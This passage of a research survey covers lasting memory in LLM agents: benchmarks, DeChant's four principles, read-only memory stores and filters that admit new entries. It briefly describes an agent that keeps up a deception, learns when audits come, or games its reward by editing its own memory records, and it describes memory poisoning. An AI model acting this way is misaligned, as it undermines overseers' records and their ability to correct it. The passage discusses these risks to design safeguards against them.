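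With a language model as the evaluator, however, the first deletion rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. An evaluator that misjudges attempts will also delete useful records, so its accuracy limits how well selective writing can work.

Xiong and colleagues also capped the health-records memory at its original 100 records, so the agent had to drop one whenever it went over the limit. The agent still did better than with 100 fixed records, so it learned by replacing records, and the improvement didn't depend on a larger memory.

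### Plain history against managed memory

If rewriting notes loses information, an agent might do better by rereading its history. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on tasks in six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and strategic games. In each field, the problems share a hidden structure that the agent can discover only through experience.

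In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so remembering these details helps. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

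To separate learning from the model's existing ability, the researchers run every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on each problem. If the average scores are $r_{\text{with}}$ and $r_{\text{without}}$, and the highest possible score is $r_{\max}$, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{without}}}.$$

If a system scores 0.5 without experience and 0.6 with it, out of a possible 1, its gain is 0.2, because it has achieved a fifth of the possible improvement.

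Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full conversation history in context performed best, with a gain of 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad that it updated every turn. ACE, the playbook method from the previous section, came tenth with 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 for a full run.

The notepad reduced performance more than these gains suggest. Asawa and colleagues also report a reward score, which compares each system with a fixed reference, GPT-5.4 starting fresh. Sonnet scored 22.3% with plain history and 3.5% with the notepad. Both versions used the same model, so the notepad version probably also did worse when starting fresh, and keeping notes may have distracted it from the task.

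Agents that used plain history relied too heavily on recent problems and too little on older ones that were still relevant. Across the benchmark, many systems also kept incorrect early beliefs after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

Written notes can still help. In four repeated runs on ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 51.6% of tasks without memory, 75.3% with ACE, and 91.1% with separate logs of past attempts. Even this last baseline involved some writing, because each log was summarised, though the logs were never merged.

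On AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone and computer apps, ACE did better than the logs with two of the four models tested. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE completed 74% of tasks, compared with 70% for the best version of the logs and 68% without memory. With Qwen3.5-27B, a version of ACE that had access to correct answers completed 76%, compared with 73% for the logs. The logs did better with the other two models.

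The best type of memory seems to depend on the task. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods with models that only read a long context, and found that memory helped most when the current context was insufficient or the task was hard. Methods that store procedures worked better on tasks that require taking actions, provided the stored experience matched the structure of the new task. Methods that look up past records still did well on tasks that depended mainly on knowledge.

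### Why agents can't keep every episode

Although episodes did so well in their experiments, Zhang and colleagues don't think an agent can rely on them indefinitely. The history grows for as long as the agent is in use. The agent also can't easily combine parts of different episodes to solve a new problem unless it first works out what they have in common. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, makes a similar case. It describes a progression from storing past attempts, to correcting them, to drawing general rules from many of them.

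Lengthening the prompt did limited harm by itself in the tests so far. When the researchers added unsolved puzzles to grow the prompt from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000, accuracy fell by less than 4 points. Increasing the number of solved puzzles from 400 to 1,200 didn't improve accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored 61.0% with 400 and 59.2% with 1,200, and Claude Opus 5 scored 87.6% and 86.0%. The extra solutions also made every question more expensive to answer.

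Summaries save space, but they can drop details that a later task needs. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that consolidation may delete a date or an identifier and still leave a summary that scores well on general tests of recall. If the agent has thrown away the original, it can't recover the detail. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future systems to store lessons separately from episodes. The agent would write lessons only occasionally and could check them against the episodes behind them.

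## Memory that people or outside programs control

Keeping the original episodes from which an agent drew its lessons helps only if those episodes stay unchanged. An agent that can edit its lessons can often edit its episodes too, because both are files it can write to. A developer can prevent this by giving some control over memory to a person who approves new entries, or to something outside the agent, such as a program that filters entries or a file system that rejects certain changes.

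### DeChant's four principles

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes rules for agents with *episodic memory*, meaning records of events the agent took part in. He expects these records to make agents better at planning, solving problems and learning, but also harder to predict and control. An agent that remembers what it has told people could keep up a deception for longer. An agent that remembers past safety audits could learn when to expect the next one. A household robot could retain things its owners would rather keep private.

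The same records would let people check what an agent has done, so DeChant doesn't want to ban them. He proposes four principles instead.

1. People should be able to interpret the memories, either directly, as with text or video, or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. Users should be able to detach the memories from the rest of the system.
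4. AI agents should not be able to edit their own memories.

The second and third principles are linked, since a user can be sure of deleting a record completely only if it is separate from the model. An agent's own history is also unusually easy to keep from it. An agent with internet access can look up a fact about the world that developers left out of its training data, but it can't look up its own past actions. Users could also add records of events that the agent never experienced, as examples to follow or as warnings.

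The fourth principle exists to prevent *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward for each parcel that its memory lists as delivered. It could raise its reward by delivering more parcels or by changing the list. If it can't change the list, it has to deliver more parcels to earn more reward.

DeChant says little about how much these rules would reduce learning, and he reports no experiments. His main concern is detachability. Human memories are spread over many regions of the brain, so a design that keeps a system's memories in one removable place may not support everything that people do with memory. He thinks other designs might avoid this loss, and he leaves the trade-off between safety and usefulness open. At least some learning is possible under such rules, since the agent in *Memento*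 improved with a removable store that kept every past case unchanged.

### Adding, changing and deleting

DeChant explains that the fourth principle bars an agent from adding or deleting memories as well as changing them, though he accepts that memories have to be "edited" when they are created. He probably means that an automatic process should record each event and that the agent should only be able to read the record. The agent could still learn from experience, because new records would keep arriving, but it couldn't record its own conclusions.

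Adding, changing and deleting are separate permissions, and withholding each has a different effect on learning.

| What the agent may do | What it can learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only read | Nothing lasting, unless someone else writes it down | Errors remain until someone else corrects them |
| Read and add | New facts, lessons and corrections | The store keeps growing, and false entries stay in it |
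| Read, add and delete | The same, and it can remove errors | It may delete something it later needs |
| Read, add, change and delete | The same, and it can merge or reword entries | It may also distort old entries |

An agent can still record corrections in an *append-only* store, where it can add entries but can't change or delete them. Suppose entry 12 lists a customer's address in Leeds, and the customer moves to York. The agent adds the new address as entry 57. It has learned the address if it finds entry 57 when it next needs it and knows that later entries take priority. If its search returns only entry 12, it will send the customer's next parcel to Leeds. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, agents that could only add lessons to memory learned more than agents that could rewrite them.

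Permission to change entries is hard to separate from permission to delete them. An agent that can change an entry can replace it with a blank, and an agent that can add and delete entries can replace one with an altered copy. A developer who wants to protect old records therefore has to withhold both permissions.

Even then, the delivery robot could add entries for parcels it never delivered. The developer could prevent this by giving it an automatic log of events that it can read but not write, and a separate notebook in which it can write anything. If the reward depends only on the log, the robot can learn freely from its notes but can't use them to inflate its reward.

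### Memory stores in Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a service called Claude Managed Agents that lets developers control which memory an agent can write to. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, an agent normally starts each session without memory of earlier ones, but a developer can attach up to eight *memory stores*, each of which appears to the agent as a folder of text files. Each store is read-write by default, but the developer can make it read-only. The file system rejects writes to a read-only store, so this limit doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

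The service follows the first three of DeChant's principles fairly closely. People can read the files, developers can add or delete them, and the stores are separate from the model, although a developer can't attach or remove a store during a session. The service follows the fourth principle only when the developer chooses read-only access.

Anthropic describes no append-only setting, but a developer can approximate this by attaching an old store as read-only and a new one as read-write. The agent can then build on its old notes without altering them, though it can still rewrite the new ones. Anthropic recommends this arrangement when a store has grown too large.

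Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar arrangement, in which agents can read a company-wide store but write only to stores for individual users. This also limits the damage from *memory poisoning*, in which someone plants false or harmful material in an agent's memory. Poisoned notes from work with one user can't reach other users through the shared store.

Read-write stores protect old notes with a history that keeps every earlier version and records which session made each change. If an agent corrupts a note, a developer can find the earlier text and restore it, so the agent can learn without any restriction on its writes. But the history doesn't stop the agent from acting on a bad note before anyone notices it.

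Anthropic may delete versions of a note after 30 days, although it always keeps the recent versions of notes still in the store, and developers can export versions to keep them longer. Developers can also erase the text of an old version, such as one containing a leaked password, while keeping the record of who changed it and when. If an agent's behaviour drifted over six months, as in the Oxford essay's example of a coding assistant, the notes that caused the drift might be gone unless someone had exported them.

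If a store can hold at most 10,000 notes, an agent that has filled it can record something new only by changing or deleting an old note. An append-only store has the opposite restriction, since the agent can add notes but can't change or delete existing ones. If the developer applied both restrictions, an agent with a full store could learn nothing more by writing to it until someone made room or attached another store.

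### Dreaming into a separate store

Notes that an agent writes session by session tend to accumulate duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes dreaming, a process for cleaning up these notes that the company offers as a research preview. A dreaming job reads one memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions. It then writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries and adding patterns found in the transcripts. It never changes the original store.

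The developer can inspect the new store and then use or discard it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which introduced dreaming in May, also describes an option to update the memory automatically, without this review.

Dreaming is a form of consolidation, but it avoids a weakness in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where a lesson disappeared for good if the model left it out of the rewritten list. If a dreaming job leaves out a useful lesson, the original store still contains it. The model can also check its notes against the transcripts.

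Someone still has to notice the omission, though, and a person reading thousands of notes may miss it. A better check would be to run the agent on the same new tasks with each store before choosing between them. Anthropic suggests deleting the original store after switching to the new one as one way to tidy up, but the developer then loses the protection.

Anthropic reports results from its customers. The retailer Rakuten says memory reduced its agents' first-pass errors by 97%, and Wisedocs says memory made document verification 30% faster. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, says completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests with dreaming.

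The companies made these claims in product announcements, without giving the number of tasks or explaining how they made the comparisons. A sixfold increase also means Harvey's agents completed at most about 17% of the tasks before the increase. None of the companies compares read-only with read-write memory, so their results can't show how much a restriction would reduce learning.

### Filters that admit or refuse new entries

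People can't review every note that a busy agent wants to save, but a program can. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint from March, tested a filter that gives each new item $K$ a score:

$$S(K) = w_1 s_{\text{reputation}}(K) + w_2 s_{\text{novelty}}(K) + w_3 s_{\text{reliability}}(K).$$

Reputation reflects how trustworthy the source is, and reliability depends on labels such as whether the source is peer-reviewed. Novelty measures how much an item differs from those already in the store. The weights $w$ set how much each part counts, and in the experiments reputation counted most. Items that score above a threshold enter the active store. The rest go to an archive, which the model doesn't search when it answers questions. This filter handles separate items whose sources people can check, unlike the gates that networks learn for their internal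 memory.

The first test used 50 items: 10 correct facts and 40 distractors. Claude Sonnet 4 answered questions using the store and was right 13.3% of the time without the filter and 100% of the time with it. The filter admitted 12 to 14 items, including all 10 correct facts.

The test's design strongly favours filtering. Zahn and Chana gave every correct fact a reputable source and every distractor a poor one, so the filter could separate most of them without judging their content. Filtering by the reliability label alone gave 100% accuracy, while filtering by novelty alone gave 58%. They also wrote the distractors to resemble the questions, which made an unfiltered search likely to return them instead of the facts. No useful fact came from a poor source, so a strict filter could reject those sources without losing anything useful.

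The benefit also depended on the number of distractors, and later tests on other material confirmed this. The table shows accuracy without the filter, then with it.

| Material | Two distractors per fact (%) | Eight distractors per fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Facts from Wikipedia | 98.6 → 98.2 | 72.6 → 97.7 |
| Invented drug measurements | 98.6 → 98.8 | 32.0 → 96.6 |
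| Claims from recent research papers | 94.8 → 98.0 | 45.2 → 93.6 |

Free writing did little or no harm with two distractors per fact, but a great deal with eight. With eight, the harm was smaller on Wikipedia facts than on the other material. Claude already knew many of the Wikipedia facts from training and could recognise some of the false statements, but it had no way to know the invented drug measurements.

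The Wikipedia test also measured how many useful items the filter refused. Given 73 correct facts and 292 distractors, the filter admitted all the facts and only 29 to 37 distractors, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 98.1%. When Zahn and Chana removed the reliability labels, the filter admitted 72 facts and about 83 distractors, and accuracy was 96.4%. The filter refused almost nothing useful even without the labels, but it still had the reputation scores, which may also have matched the truth more closely than they would in ordinary use.

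Trusting a source for its reputation causes errors when a reputable source is wrong. In another version of the first test, accuracy fell from 98% to 78% when 5% of the trusted sources contained false facts, and to 30% when 30% did. Each run had only ten facts, so these figures are rough. Zahn and Chana didn't test true facts from sources of poor reputation, which would show how much learning the filter prevents.

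The novelty score may also lead the filter to reject corrections. A note giving a customer's new address looks much like the note giving the old one, so it scores low on novelty even though it matters. Zahn and Chana handle updates separately, archiving the old version and linking it to the new one. In their test, this let the system answer every question about earlier values, while a system that overwrote those values answered none. But the test gave the system every update, so it doesn't show whether the filter would have admitted them.

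An agent can also write everything to memory and filter items when it reads them. Zahn and Chana tested this by having Claude judge each retrieved item before answering. With four distractors per Wikipedia fact, filtering on reading scored 97.7% and filtering on writing 96.8%, so restricting writes did not improve accuracy. With eight distractors per invented drug measurement, filtering on writing scored 96.6%, but filtering on reading scored only 80.2% because the search often failed to return the correct item. Filtering on reading also took nine model calls per question instead of one, but it keeps an item judged useless for one question available for the next.

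### Human review of repeated claims

Agents often learn from their own work, so a filter may have no outside source whose reputation it can check. Relying on agreement among several agents instead can mislead, because their reports may not be independent. Qi, Xu and Li (2026) point out in *When Not to Write Memory* that five agents reporting the same thing may all have copied one outdated note.

The program GovMem groups reports that share a source, prompt or tool, so that copies don't count as independent evidence. It also looks for contrary evidence and checks whether a claim holds only in certain situations. It then accepts the claim into memory, rejects it or sends it to a person.

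Qi and colleagues tested several rules on 120 candidate memories taken from records of agents' work and project reports. Human reviewers had judged 67 of the candidates safe and useful enough to save. Some of the counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Rule | Good memories accepted (of 67) | Bad memories accepted (of 53) | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 67 | 53 | 0 |
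| Check source and scope | 66 | 39 | 5 |
| Let GPT-5.5 decide | 65 | 7 | 45 |
| Review every claim whose reports aren't independent | 59 | 2 | 59 |
| GovMem | 30 | 1 | 83 |

GovMem accepted only one bad memory, but it also accepted fewer than half of the good ones. It rejected six candidates outright, none of them good, and sent the other 37 good memories to a person for review. Approving all 37 would only delay the agent's learning, but if nobody reads them, the agent loses 55% of the good memories. The simpler rule in the fourth row accepted one more bad memory and 29 more good ones, and sent fewer to a person. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem doesn't outperform it.

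Even a short delay can matter when information goes out of date quickly. If a lesson would help with the next 100 tasks and a reviewer approves it after 10, the agent misses a tenth of the benefit. If the lesson would help with only the next 20 tasks, the same delay makes the agent miss half the benefit.

Human reviewers also disagree. In a harder test with 133 candidate memories from coding agents, two reviewers gave the same verdict on only 59%. Most disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate or look into it further, and the reviewers never both wanted to accept the same one. After settling their differences, they rejected 114 and marked 19 for further review. Many of the rejected candidates were routine test output, lists of files or agents' accounts of failed repairs.

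Most of these 133 notes were borderline cases or claims that GovMem had accepted but that already looked suspicious, so they don't show how often coding agents produce useful memories. Qi and colleagues prepared a test of whether bad memories harm an agent's later judgments but hadn't run it. Their results therefore describe the quality of what enters the store, and we don't know how much that quality affects the agent's work.

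### Rules against contradiction

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework that combines a filter with a permanent log. A program outside the agent compares each proposed addition, $\Delta M$, with a set of protected facts, $M_{\text{core}}$:

$$M_t = \begin{cases} M_{t-1} \cup \Delta M & \text{if } \Delta M \text{ is consistent with } M_{\text{core}} \\ M_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

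Such a rule would keep out an invented claim that contradicts something the agent knows, but it would also keep out a legitimate update. If the customer's address in Leeds is a protected fact, the program rejects the new address in York. Lam and colleagues also use a changed address to illustrate this problem, which they call "knowledge ossification", and they say that telling an update from an error is still an unsolved problem. In a changing environment, the rule would cause intransigence on the facts that need revising. It would also admit a false claim that doesn't contradict any protected fact.

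The second part of the framework deals with errors that get past the filter. Suppose a user says they like mildly spicy food. After several rewrites, the agent's notes might say the user loves very spicy food. Lam and colleagues would keep an append-only log of the original conversations beside the editable notes, and regularly correct the notes against it.

They argue that correcting the notes periodically limits how far the notes can drift. If each rewrite adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, then $T$ rewrites can add up to $T\epsilon$. Correcting the notes after every $N$ rewrites reduces the limit to about $N\epsilon$, plus any error that the correction misses. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the limit after 1,000 rewrites is 1 without corrections and about 0.05 with a correction every 50 rewrites, if the corrections miss nothing. But this depends on the correction working well, which is the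 hardest part to achieve.

The framework is only a proposal so far. Lam and colleagues list hypotheses and suggest ways to test them, but they don't measure how much drift the framework would prevent or how many useful memories it would reject.

### Evidence on task success

None of these works compares an agent's success at its tasks with and without human approval, or with read-only and read-write memory. The closest evidence comes from Xiong and colleagues' experiments, in which the strictest rule helped all three agents. But that rule used a stand-in for a human reviewer that was never wrong, took no time and cost nothing.

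Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning What to Retain*, measured task success with and without a filter on what is written to memory. The memory is shared by a team of language models and lasts only while they work on one problem. A learned gate saves a reasoning step if the step is relevant and isn't already in the memory. Without the gate, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.7% on a set of mathematics problems and from 89.8% to 84.4% on programming problems.

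However, a version that passed on the entire history scored 70.3% and 89.1%, almost the same as the version with the gate. The full-history version used about 1.7 times as much computation on mathematics and twice as much on programming. The gate therefore saved a lot of computation, but the evidence that it improved the answers is weaker.

To measure how much outside control over lasting memory limits learning, a researcher could give copies of one agent the same tasks in the same order. One copy would have read-only memory, another could only add notes, a third could write freely, and a fourth would need a person's approval for each change. Some facts should change halfway through, because otherwise a rule that prevents corrections would look harmless. The researcher would compare the copies on new tasks, count the useful notes each rule kept out, and factor in the reviewer's time.
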